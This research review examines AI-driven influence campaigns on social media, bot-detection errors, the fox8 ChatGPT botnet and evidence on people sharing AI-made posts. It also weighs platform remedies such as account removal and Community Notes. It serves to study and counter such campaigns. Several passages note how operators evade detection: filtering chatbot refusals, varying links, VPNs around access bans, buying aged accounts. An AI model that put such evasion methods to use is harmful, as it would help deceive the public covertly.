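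Gallwitz and Kreil then looked at flagged accounts one by one. A study of vaccine tweets had counted almost 198,000 accounts as bots, and its lead author shared the list. They sampled accounts from it, and 116 of the 121 that still existed showed no sign of automation. Their owners included a paediatric nurse practitioner in New York and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five used some automation, but not to criticise vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil also checked a sample of 109 flagged accounts that followed German political parties and found no bots. More than a fifth of those accounts had tweeted only once. They concluded that Botometer studies had investigated only the program's mistakes, and that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot.

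Botometer's makers accused such critics of cherry-picking. Cresci, Yang and colleagues, including Menczer, give the fullest reply in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). They object that politicians' accounts are a poor test because staff often run them with special software. They also say that Gallwitz and Kreil changed their definition of a bot from case to case, ignored suspended accounts, and inspected only 0.04% of the flagged party followers.

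The complaint about definitions is fair. Cresci and colleagues count any partly automated account as a bot, while Gallwitz and Kreil count only fake people controlled by someone with sinister aims. An automatic news feed is a bot only under the first definition. But even that definition doesn't justify Botometer's results for German politicians. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians it had wrongly flagged, and only one showed any automation, a link that copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had not been tweeting.

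A sample's reliability depends on its size and hardly at all on the fraction of accounts it covers, so the 0.04% coverage is a weak objection. If one in ten of the flagged followers had been bots, the chance of finding none among 109 would have been about one in 100,000. Suspended accounts are a stronger objection, because platforms suspend bots more often than they suspend people. Eleven accounts in the vaccine sample had disappeared before anyone could check them. Even if all 11 were bots, 88% of the flagged accounts in that sample belonged to people.

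The critics therefore have the stronger argument about counting bots with an unchecked threshold. Both sides give much the same practical advice, which is to check a sample of the results by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser think Botometer can still be useful as one step in an investigation, and they acknowledge that its next version performed better.

The 2018 studies therefore probably misclassified some people as bots and some bots as people. The MIT team showed that the gap between false and true news remained after they removed accounts that Botometer classified as automated, which is a weaker result than showing that it remained after they removed the actual bots.

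### AI-run accounts that pass as people

The critics mostly worried about software that mistakes people for bots. Language models make it more likely that the software will mistake bots for people, which leads to overestimates of how much of the spreading is done by humans.

If language models run the 600 automated accounts in the example and the detector now catches only 20% of them, the other 480 will be counted as people. Suppose each automated account reshares 20 times and each person twice. Ignoring any people wrongly flagged as automated, people will seem to have made 92% of the reshares when they made 61%. Fake engagement would look like a breakout, and the reshare rate would seem higher than it was.

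The fox8 network is a real case of bots that are hard to tell from people, and a counterexample to the claim that malicious social bots don't exist. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer report that their own detector, Botometer, gave the network's accounts human-like scores. Software for recognising AI-written text couldn't separate them from people either. Most of the accounts were over seven years old, and they posted a natural-looking mix of original tweets, replies and retweets.

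Yang and Menczer searched for accidentally posted chatbot refusals and found 9,112 accounts, but when they checked 100 by hand, about 76 seemed to belong to people quoting or discussing ChatGPT. Some of the rest kept linking to the same three websites, and a search for those links led to the fox8 accounts. These accounts also followed one another in an unnaturally even pattern, each with about 14 followers from inside the network. An operator who filtered out the refusals and varied the links would have removed the clues that the search relied on.

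More recent work assumes that older methods are failing. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that bots driven by language models have notably reduced the performance of the best existing detectors. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) examines how well detection would work if the text of posts became useless as evidence and only an account's history remained. This approach is sensible because operators can't change an account's history, though they can buy old accounts on a grey market, as the paper notes.

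### Looking for campaigns instead of accounts

A detector can look for clusters of AI-written posts instead of judging each account separately. Grimme (2026) tested this approach in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*. He generated messages with a GPT model, hid them in real streams of posts and trained software to recognise them one at a time. He then combined the results by user, period and topic. The method recovered clear patterns from the campaigns he had planted.

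Combining weak evidence from many posts can help a great deal. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of human posts and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least half of one person's 20 posts is less than one in 100,000. But the mistakes probably aren't independent, because the detector could repeatedly flag someone whose ordinary style resembles a chatbot's.

When Grimme applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election, he found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. These findings don't show how many accounts were run by AI, because a voter who asks ChatGPT to reword her opinions also produces AI-written text, and thousands of people can start posting about one topic after a debate without coordinating. Grimme knew the right answer for the artificial campaigns, but nobody knows it for the election.

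*TeleTwin* (2026) adds campaign channels to a simulated version of Telegram based on as many as 195 real channels, so researchers know which channels a detector should flag. The simulated channels can forward a campaign's posts or restate its message in new words, and researchers can measure both. The test also sets each detector to catch 80% of the campaign channels, then compares how many ordinary channels it wrongly flags on each political side. A detector that mostly flags one side may be detecting opinions instead of coordination.

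Searching for coordination would catch the paid workers behind false personas, whom a bot detector should classify as human. But activists also coordinate, and their posts don't show whether they have been open about it.

### What outsiders can no longer see

In 2023, Twitter ended the free access to its data that most of this research had relied on. Botometer needed fresh tweets for every account it scored, and with free access one researcher could score up to 43,200 accounts a day. The search that uncovered fox8, which ran until April 2023, also used Twitter's data service.

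Researchers with access can still study X, but testing detectors on current accounts has become harder just as the accounts have changed. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, for example, relies on 2,432 labelled accounts from an existing public Twitter dataset. A detector can do well on such data and still miss the accounts that operators run now.

Researchers also lost much of the material that platforms used to hand over after removing a campaign. DiResta, who helped analyse such data at the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes the practice in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company gave outside researchers posts from six networks that it had linked to China and Iran. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 had no likes. Outsiders could therefore quickly establish that most of the posts had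 failed.

Platforms also have evidence that they seldom share, such as IP addresses (which give a rough location), login patterns and the devices people use. This evidence can show that one operator controls many accounts, or that a network is run from China. As DiResta points out, it doesn't always show who is in charge or whether a government gave the orders.

### X's 200,000 Chinese accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. It said that 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. Axios covered the finding under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), but X's figures don't support that claim about the cause of public anger.

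X published a few sample posts but no list of accounts. Darren Linvill of Clemson University noticed an obscure hashtag in the samples and searched for it in an archive that keeps posts from suspended accounts. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill said that no real people saw these posts about data centers.

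That is slightly overstated, because people can see a post without reacting to it, and one hashtag might not lead to all 200 accounts. But it is much better evidence about reach than X provided. A University of Pennsylvania survey that month found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area.

The case for a Chinese origin is stronger. Some of X's samples matched images from the campaign OpenAI reported in June. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (OpenAI, 2026) says those operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs, services that disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's ban on access from China. That evidence covers only the accounts posting about data centres. X hasn't said what the other 199,800 accounts were doing or how it linked them to China.

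Investigators can also connect accounts by how they interact. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes X accounts that claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. None seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly amplified accounts in the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign. The amplification suggests a connection, though it is weaker evidence than a match between a prompt and a post.

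### The network that defended Nvidia

In November 2026, dozens of accounts defended Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after an allegation about him appeared in the press. Six of them made the same point about chip exports in nearly the same words. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang* identifies them as part of a network of more than 400 apparent false personas on X, Bluesky and Reddit. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, investigated the accounts.

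The accounts had taken Nvidia's side on chip exports for a year. Dozens of them had replied more than 100 times to one former official who wants tighter controls. The network also supported the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan's civil war. Few ordinary users would hold strong views on both subjects, so the combination suggests an operator with several clients. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business.

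Even if that is right, it doesn't show who paid. Nvidia said it had only recently become aware of the accounts and had failed to identify their source. It is also unclear how much of the posting was automated. One account sent the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes, which could have been caused by a faulty script or a careless worker.

X's location labels were little help. Since November 2025, X has shown the country or region where each account seems to operate, based on its IP addresses. It listed about 80% of the network as American, but for nearly all of those accounts it warned that the location might not be accurate, which suggests they used a VPN.

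The labels can also make honest people look suspicious. An American who has moved to Canada and never updated her profile will seem to be lying about where she lives. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. By design, X's label contradicted that claim for half of them, so the sample doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

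After the labels appeared, the contradicted accounts posted 13.1% less than expected from the change in the other accounts. The drop was 29.2% for accounts that X placed in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, with no clear change for those in Europe. Chuai and colleagues suggest that real moves are more common between the United States and places such as Europe, which would fit this pattern. Before the labels, the contradicted accounts had posted more about scams and cryptocurrency than the others but had shown no particular political leaning, so many may have been run by fraudsters rather than propagandists.

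The location labels didn't measurably change average engagement per post, perhaps because they appear on the profile page and not beside each post. Because the labels show only location, readers can't use them to distinguish a bot from a person in the same place.

### Data that would settle who is who

Platforms' private records would settle much of the dispute over which accounts are automated, but only if outsiders could check the conclusions. In 2022, Twitter said that fewer than 5% of its accounts were fake or spam, and Elon Musk dismissed the figure (Nieman Lab, *How many bots are on Twitter?*, 2022).

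A convincing study would start with a random sample of the accounts that shared a campaign's posts, drawn before the platform suspended any of them. The platform would supply login, device and posting records for the sample. Independent checkers would label each account as automated or human without knowing how a detector had classified it. Comparing their labels with the detector's would give the error rates used in the correction formula, measured on the accounts in dispute.

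The checkers would have to examine a large sample of the accounts that the detector marked as people, as well as accounts it flagged. In the example of 10,000 accounts, only 60 of the 8,520 marked as people were automated. Checking 500 of those 8,520 would find three or four automated accounts, too few for a good estimate of how many the detector missed.

AI companies could provide records of which posts their models wrote, as OpenAI has done for some campaigns, but they have no such records when an operator runs an open model on its own computer. A platform might also be unable to distinguish a worker typing into a browser from an AI agent controlling the browser. Investigators need evidence such as contracts or bank transfers to identify the client, and neither the platform nor the AI company is likely to have it.

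## Whether people pass on AI-made material as readily as other material

Readers have as much trouble as researchers recognising AI-written posts. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people real LinkedIn posts and posts that a language model had rewritten. Participants recognised only 43% of the rewritten posts, and they trusted rewritten posts about as much as the originals. Telling the model not to sound like AI didn't make its posts harder to spot than asking it to refine them.

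In the older pattern, automated accounts post material and people pass it on. This can hold for AI-written campaigns only if people share AI-written posts as readily as others. They might do so if they can't tell that a model wrote them, but trusting a post isn't the same as sharing it. People share pictures they know are fake because they find them funny, and they tell survey researchers they would share things that they never actually would.

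### Fakes that other users noticed

Some of the best evidence on actual sharing comes from Community Notes, through which volunteers on X add corrections to misleading posts. For *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 with notes that other users had rated helpful. They used a language model to search the notes, not the posts, for statements that AI had made the content. This identified 6,024 posts as AI-made, about 7% of the total.

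The AI-made posts got more reposts than the other misleading posts, even after the researchers adjusted for topic, type of media, follower count and other factors. They also got more views, which makes it possible to work out roughly how willing people were to repost what they saw:

| AI-made posts compared with other misleading posts | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 16.9% more | 15.9% more |
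| Views | 40.2% more | 12.3% more |
| Reposts per view | about 17% fewer | about 3% more |

The last row is the first row divided by the second. It suggests that people passed on AI-made fakes about as readily as other misleading posts, and that the fakes got more reposts largely because more people saw them. But reposts also bring views, so the two can't be fully separated.

The accounts behind the AI-made posts averaged 596,000 followers, compared with 882,000 for the others, and were about 16 months younger. A few very large accounts probably make up much of both follower averages, but large followings clearly don't explain the extra reposts.

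The method finds only the AI content that a volunteer noticed and mentioned. A volunteer might recognise a fake photograph of a politician, but would be much less likely to realise that a model had written Dana's complaint about her water bill. A note on her post would probably dispute the claim about bills without mentioning AI, so the study would count the post as not AI-made. About 87% of the AI-made posts contained an image, a video or an animation, and some of the rest linked to one. The study is therefore good evidence about pictures and videos but poor evidence about text.

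A post has to be seen before anyone writes a note about it, which could also distort the comparison. A false claim from a famous account might attract a note immediately, while a fake from a small account might have to go viral first. Since the AI-made posts came from smaller accounts, they could look more viral than AI-made posts usually are. The repost counts also don't separate reposts by people from reposts by bots.

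People may have shared many of the posts as jokes. About 19% of the AI-made posts were about entertainment, compared with 10% of the others, and a language model rated 77% of the AI-made posts hardly believable, compared with 62% of the others. People can repost a funny fake without being fooled by it, so those reposts are weak evidence that they would pass on a serious false claim, such as one about water bills.

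In a campaign that relies mainly on text, AI might be most useful for illustrating the posts. Across all the misleading posts in the study, those with an image got 30% more reposts than those without any media, and those with a video got 46% more, after adjustment for other factors. The study can't show that the images caused the extra reposts, but an operator can now add one to every post for almost nothing.

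### Text that software flagged

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, used automated detectors to find AI-generated images and text in 24.7 million tweets about the US presidential election from July to September 2024. They asked GPT-4o whether each image was AI-generated, and trained a smaller model to recognise AI-written text. These detectors classified about 12% of the images but only 1.4% of the texts as AI-generated.

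Small detector errors could badly distort the figure for text. Both detectors did very well in tests, but about half of the test material was AI-made, a far larger share than among real tweets. If the text detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written tweets, nearly three-quarters of the tweets it flagged would be human-written. It could also have missed text from models or prompts unlike those in its training data.

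According to the paper, about 3% of text sharers posted 80% of the AI-written text, and 10% of image sharers posted 80% of the AI-made images. These percentages seem to refer to everyone who posted text or images, including the many who posted nothing made by AI. Only 5.5% of users posted any AI-written text, so the 3% would be more than half of those who did, and may not be comparable to the supersharers of fake news.

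The team then looked for the accounts whose AI-made posts got the most retweets. It scored each account by the largest number h for which h of its AI-made posts had at least h retweets each. An account with five such posts that each got five retweets would score 5. The top 1% was 175 accounts for text and 128 for images, and both groups had higher Botometer scores than the accounts below them.

This could mean that automated accounts are good at getting AI-made material retweeted. But Botometer could score only accounts created before May 2023, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the retweets came from people or other bots. Paid subscriptions may also have helped, since 83% of the top image accounts had X Premium, which gives subscribers priority in replies and searches. The researchers also didn't compare the retweets of an account's AI-made posts with those of its other posts,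 so their results can't show whether people prefer either kind.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd*, compared AI-written text with human text, though they measured votes instead of sharing. They ran a detector on 9 million long comments posted on 51 Reddit forums between 2022 and 2024. For each forum and month with enough comments of both kinds, they compared scores (upvotes minus downvotes). About three-quarters of the 102 comparisons showed no consistent difference. In all the others except r/worldnews in June 2023, the comments that the detector attributed to AI scored higher, including on r/politics in August and October 2024.

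An upvote is a smaller commitment than a reshare, which puts a post in front of one's own followers. The comparison also didn't adjust for length, and the AI comments were much longer, averaging 419 words on discussion forums compared with 253 for the others. Readers may be rewarding effort, or what looks like it. Several of the months in which AI did better came from r/teenagers, where the detector flagged comments from before ChatGPT existed. The team found these early comments repetitive and badly punctuated and attributed them to older text generators, but the detector may have mistaken teenagers' spam for AI.

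La Cava and colleagues left out comments shorter than about 190 words because detectors are less reliable on short text. Most tweets are far shorter. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that even on Reddit, a detector tested on text from four language models did not reliably recognise machine-written comments.

### One propaganda site, with and without AI

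Researchers don't need an AI detector if a campaign's output shows when it started using AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site. On 20 September it began publishing rewritten articles, one of which carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included leftover notes about the slant the operators had asked for, such as favouring Republicans.

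After the site adopted AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. It covered a wider range of topics, drew on Fox News and Russian state media, and ran more about guns and crime. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, but leftover notes show that they also used AI to rate the importance of possible source articles, which would have saved them more work.

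The team then had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after. Both sets persuaded readers, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. They were no less willing to share the AI-assisted articles. The test was demanding because the earlier articles were copied from people who write partisan news for a living.

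Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated the site's false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. But that was one of about a dozen carefully invented stories, and Wack and colleagues think most of the site's articles served mainly to make it look like a real news outlet. AI can therefore help a false story spread without having written it, and counting how often people share AI-written articles would not capture that effect.

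### What people say they would share

In surveys, people are about as willing to share false stories from AI as false stories from humans. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, showed 988 Americans 20 false claims about COVID-19, half of them written by GPT-4. Participants believed GPT-4's claims less but were about equally willing to share both kinds. Belief in a claim correlated only weakly (0.16) with willingness to share it.

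The human claims had an advantage because they came from fact-checking sites and earlier research, so most had probably already spread widely enough for a fact-checker to check them. GPT-4's claims came from a prompt that only asked for an incorrect statement about COVID-19, so it is a little surprising that they did as well as they did.

*Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) compared human-made news items with AI versions of the same stories. The researchers gave GPT-4o real and false headlines about the war in Ukraine and had it write and illustrate its own version of each story. About 27,000 people in 27 European countries then rated eight items each, without knowing that AI had made some of them. They were willing to share 31% of the AI items and 29% of the human ones, a gap that varied little from country to country. Whether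 the story was true made more difference, as they were willing to share 34% of the real news items and 26% of the fake ones. However, all the headlines came from people, so the experiment didn't test whether AI can invent a falsehood that people want to share.

AI-written messages may do worse when they are tailored to a reader using false assumptions. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that AI-written donation appeals drew slightly more engagement than human-written ones, but that falsely personalised AI appeals did worse than generic ones. In an influence campaign, a post that wrongly assumes a reader has young children might likewise do worse than a general complaint about water bills.

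In surveys, people greatly exaggerate how much they share. The posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied got about 115 million reposts from 168 billion views, or roughly 7 reposts per 10,000 views, while the Europeans surveyed said they would share about 3,000 of every 10,000 items they saw. The material was different, and a view isn't necessarily a careful reading, but the gap seems too large for those differences alone to explain. The comparison between AI and human items could still be right if people exaggerate equally about both.

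### Telling people that AI made it

The people running a covert campaign won't disclose that AI wrote its posts, but a platform could label them. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether labels make people less willing to share.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested headline labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered both perceived accuracy and willingness to share, even when the headline was true or a person had written it. The effect was small, at 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for a "false" label. Participants had assumed that AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished the text, the label no longer made people sceptical.

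*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans that tested labels on misleading AI-made images already circulated online. An "AI-generated" label made people believe the posts less but had no clear effect on whether they said they would share them. In the first experiment, labels that called the content manipulated or false reduced both belief and stated willingness to share. These results don't necessarily conflict with Altay and Gilardi's, because an effect as small as the one they found for headlines could easily have gone undetected.

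For longer text, the label may matter even less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments for policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The labels made no significant difference to persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share. Calling the model an expert may have made its arguments more convincing, and few participants had strong feelings about the policies. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that a plainer label on a news article about universal basic income made British readers think the article was less accurate. The study didn't cover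 sharing.

| Experiment | Material | Effect of an AI label on perceived accuracy or belief | Effect on stated willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | News headlines | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Misleading AI-made images | Lower | No clear effect |
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI-written policy arguments | No clear effect | No clear effect |
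| Wang and colleagues | News article | Slightly lower | Not measured |

On this evidence, a platform that wants people to stop sharing a false post should label it as false, not just as AI-made. This also avoids having to detect AI-written text, although somebody still has to check the claim.

### Reshares of AI text from automated accounts

No published study seems to have measured how often people reshare AI-written text posted by automated accounts. The field studies on X either cover mostly images or don't separate human retweets from automated ones, and the surveys measure intentions to share. The fox8 network of ChatGPT-driven bots would suit such a study, and Yang and Menczer collected up to 200 recent tweets from each bot, along with lists of its followers. But the bots retweeted one another, so even a complete count of retweets would have to exclude the network's own to measure human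 resharing.

An experiment could largely settle whether people reshare AI-written messages as readily as human-written ones. Researchers would prepare several hundred pairs of short messages, one written by a person and the other by a language model, with both making the same accurate and harmless point. They would randomly assign the messages to automated and human-run accounts with similar histories and follower counts, to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the account. The platform would use its login records to report how many real people saw each message and how many reshared it. The main result would be reshares per view, because the number of reshares also depends on how widely the feed showed each message.

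An experiment comparing how often people reshare AI and human text would have to be large. If people reshare about 7 in every 10,000 posts they see, then by the rule of thumb for comparing two versions of a message, detecting a 20% difference would take about 570,000 views of each kind of text. The researchers would also need many different messages, because otherwise a single very funny one could decide the result. They would need users' consent too, which the Zurich team on Reddit didn't ask for, but people who know they are in an experiment may be more careful about what they share.

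People might treat harmless messages differently from propaganda, so the experiment would need a companion study of real campaigns. An AI company could identify the posts its model had written, and a platform could count the real people who saw and reshared them. Researchers could then compare those posts with the same accounts' posts from before they adopted AI, much as Wack and colleagues did with DC Weekly's articles.

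## Whether removing accounts or slowing resharing limits a campaign more

In 2018 the MIT team wanted platforms to influence what people share, and the Indiana team wanted them to curb bots, but neither team tested its remedy on a live platform. Roy, of the MIT team, advised users in MIT News to "Think before you retweet". His colleague Vosoughi thought platforms might need several tactics if some people spread false news deliberately and others unwittingly. Shao and colleagues, of the Indiana team, wrote that platforms had begun to act against bots, but that the results were hard to evaluate.

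Researchers have since measured the effects of several remedies on real platforms. In the simple model of a campaign, removing accounts lowers S, the number of seed posts, while discouraging people from sharing lowers r, the reshare rate.

### Twitter's removals in January 2021

Two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) tracked the effects in a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Less misinformation circulated afterwards, both from the removed accounts and from people who had followed them. Some people who had spread misinformation but kept their accounts also left Twitter, according to Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection*.

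The drop in sharing among followers is more informative than the drop in posts from removed accounts, which can't post. If the followers had found the same material elsewhere and shared it as before, the removals would only have changed where they got it.

McCabe and colleagues could not separate the effect of the removals from that of the 6 January attack, so it is unknown how much the removals achieved. Their data include how much the panel shared before the attack and after the removals, but not how much it would have shared had no accounts been removed. Suppose the panel shared 100 dubious links a day before the attack and 40 a day after the removals. If shock at the violence would have reduced the number to 70 anyway, the removals account for half of the fall.

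The removals also affected prominent people. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* examined vaccine-sceptical communities on Twitter, including one that contained President Trump's account. After the removals, the odds of content coming from that community were about a seventh of what earlier data predicted, though the drop later partly reversed. Influential accounts also mattered more than likely bots in the Indiana team's deletion test. The January 2021 removals are therefore better evidence for acting against influential spreaders than for acting against bots.

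People who lose an account can move to another platform. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that this is partly why researchers still disagree about whether removing accounts works. The clearest example is Parler, a fringe social network that was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) found that its rivals Gab and Rumble grew and that total activity on fringe platforms rose during those weeks. Still, a campaign aimed at the general public would find fewer ordinary people on Gab to reshare its posts.

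### Replacing lost accounts

Someone who has spent ten years gathering followers can't easily replace an account. An operator who runs fake accounts can cheaply buy more. The effect of removing such accounts depends on how long they last and how quickly the operator replaces them. If an account survives for L days on average and a replacement takes D days, each position in the network is active for a fraction

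L/(L + D)

of the time. With L at 30 and D at 2, the campaign keeps 94% of its posting. If the platform catches each account after one day, the campaign keeps only 33%. The number of accounts a platform has removed, such as X's 200,000, therefore says little about how much it has reduced a campaign. The two or three posts that each of the accounts Linvill traced had managed before X suspended it are more informative.

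The formula does not include audience size. A replacement account starts without followers, so removing the Rybar account with over 600,000 followers would probably hurt that campaign more than removing a hundred new accounts. An operator who relies on replies to other people's posts would lose less from having accounts removed.

Removing fake accounts can also reduce the effect of fake engagement, but only if the platform acts before early reactions affect who sees a post. Deleting fake likes a month later corrects the count, but by then people have already seen the post.

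When an AI company bans an operator, the operator loses a writing tool but can keep the social media accounts, as the Nine-emdash campaign did, and switch to an open model. A ban alone may therefore only delay an operator with the skills to run a model. It can do more if the company tells the platform which accounts posted the text, or if the ban comes before the accounts have an audience.

Any of these removals can be mistaken. If a platform suspended every account flagged by the detector in the earlier example, it would remove more people than bots. Platforms can make fewer mistakes by checking login records, but wrongly losing an account harms a person much more than seeing an unnecessary warning.

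### Facebook feeds without reshares

The most drastic test of slowing human sharing took place on Facebook during the 2020 US election. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some consenting users to feeds without reshared posts for three months. The sample was about 23,000 users, according to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

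Reshares normally made up about a quarter of what people saw in their feeds, according to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* Removing them cut the share of content from untrustworthy sources by nearly a third. If the posts that replaced them resembled the rest of the feed, this drop implies that reshared posts were nearly three times as likely as other posts to come from untrustworthy sources. The estimate is rough because the replacements came disproportionately from Facebook groups.

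This supports the MIT team's emphasis on people, but most of the untrustworthy content remained. People also saw less political news of every kind and knew less about current events. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the researchers as saying that reshares bring people reliable news and, "to a somewhat lesser degree", untrustworthy content. Hiding all reshares is therefore a poor way to single out propaganda. Facebook would also have a commercial reason to avoid it, since Iyer's figures imply that people without reshares spent about 5% less time on the site.

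The change had no significant effect on polarisation or on any political attitude the team measured. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment during the 2020 election, in which researchers made a larger cut, reducing what participants saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70%. They found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this material.

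These null results suggest that limiting reach for a few months during a heated election changes few opinions, which fits the finding by Eady and colleagues about Russia's posts in 2016. Someone who already distrusts the other party has years of reasons for it, and limiting reach doesn't remove them. The results don't show that the measures failed to limit reach.

The reshare experiment also can't show what would happen if a whole platform hid reshares, because everyone outside the treatment group could still see them. In the invented campaign with 100 seed posts and an r of 0.8, hiding every reshare would cut the visible shares from 500 to 100. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people can't stop a cascade like that. Even if a platform hid every reshare, a ranked feed could still recommend the seed posts to strangers, and a campaign whose posts nobody reshares would be unaffected.

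Meta helped design the study. Michael Wagner, the outside academic who assessed the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta's control of the agenda had limited the researchers' independence.

### Reminders about accuracy

Reminding people to think about accuracy, much as Roy suggested, is a gentler way to reduce r. Pennycook and Rand combined 20 of their group's experiments, with nearly 27,000 participants in total, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (2022). The reminders lowered people's stated willingness to share false headlines by 10%.

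The effect on real sharing is smaller. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that Meta's researchers ran on 33 million Facebook users. Over three weeks, they replaced an average of 3.2 ads per treated user with messages such as tips for thinking critically before sharing. Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, about 213 in every 10,000 shared some in the hour after the first message, instead of about 219, a relative reduction of 2.6%.

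The researchers detected no effect over the full three weeks. Three reminders in three weeks are easy to forget, so a second team tried about three a day on Twitter for at least eight days. Active users who had recently shared low-quality content became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to do so again.

The one-hour result calls for some caution. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested a different message on Twitter, a video about emotional manipulation, and found no meaningful change in what people posted. Only about 7.5% of the people they targeted were likely to have seen the video, so this is weak evidence that such messages fail. When they compared periods from one hour to several days, they got significant effects in opposite directions, so a researcher could easily mistake noise for a result. Such a mistake is less likely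 in the Facebook experiment because of its size.

Reminders barely burden users, and on Facebook they had no significant effect on the sharing of other posts. But they can only discourage people from sharing claims they would doubt on reflection. Marek believes that his water bill will double, so a reminder to be accurate gives him no reason to stop sharing that claim. Reminders may not sway committed supersharers either, and AI-run accounts can ignore them.

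### Notes on misleading posts

Community Notes gives readers a reason to doubt a particular claim. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated that posts from 2023 got 46.1% fewer reposts after a note appeared than they would have without it. The notes also made the repost cascades shallower. Johan Ugander, a co-author, had earlier argued for addressing person-to-person transmission.

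Over a post's whole life, however, the reduction was only 11.6%. The ratio of the two figures suggests that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. A note that appeared with half the reposts still to come would prevent about 23% of the total, and an immediate note could prevent up to 46%.

The delay helps explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that the scheme reduced total engagement with misleading tweets. A note can work well on the post that carries it even if the scheme is too slow to visibly reduce total engagement.

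AI could shorten the delay. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, but it shows a note publicly only if volunteers who usually disagree rate it as helpful. The first field test suggested that the AI notes were good but arrived late. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had their own system write 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026 and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters across the political spectrum judged the AI notes more favourably, but X showed only 13% of them publicly, compared with 18% of the human notes.

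Timing seems to explain much of that difference. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, but people could write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds, 66% of the human notes came before the AI ones, so those human notes had longer to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher.

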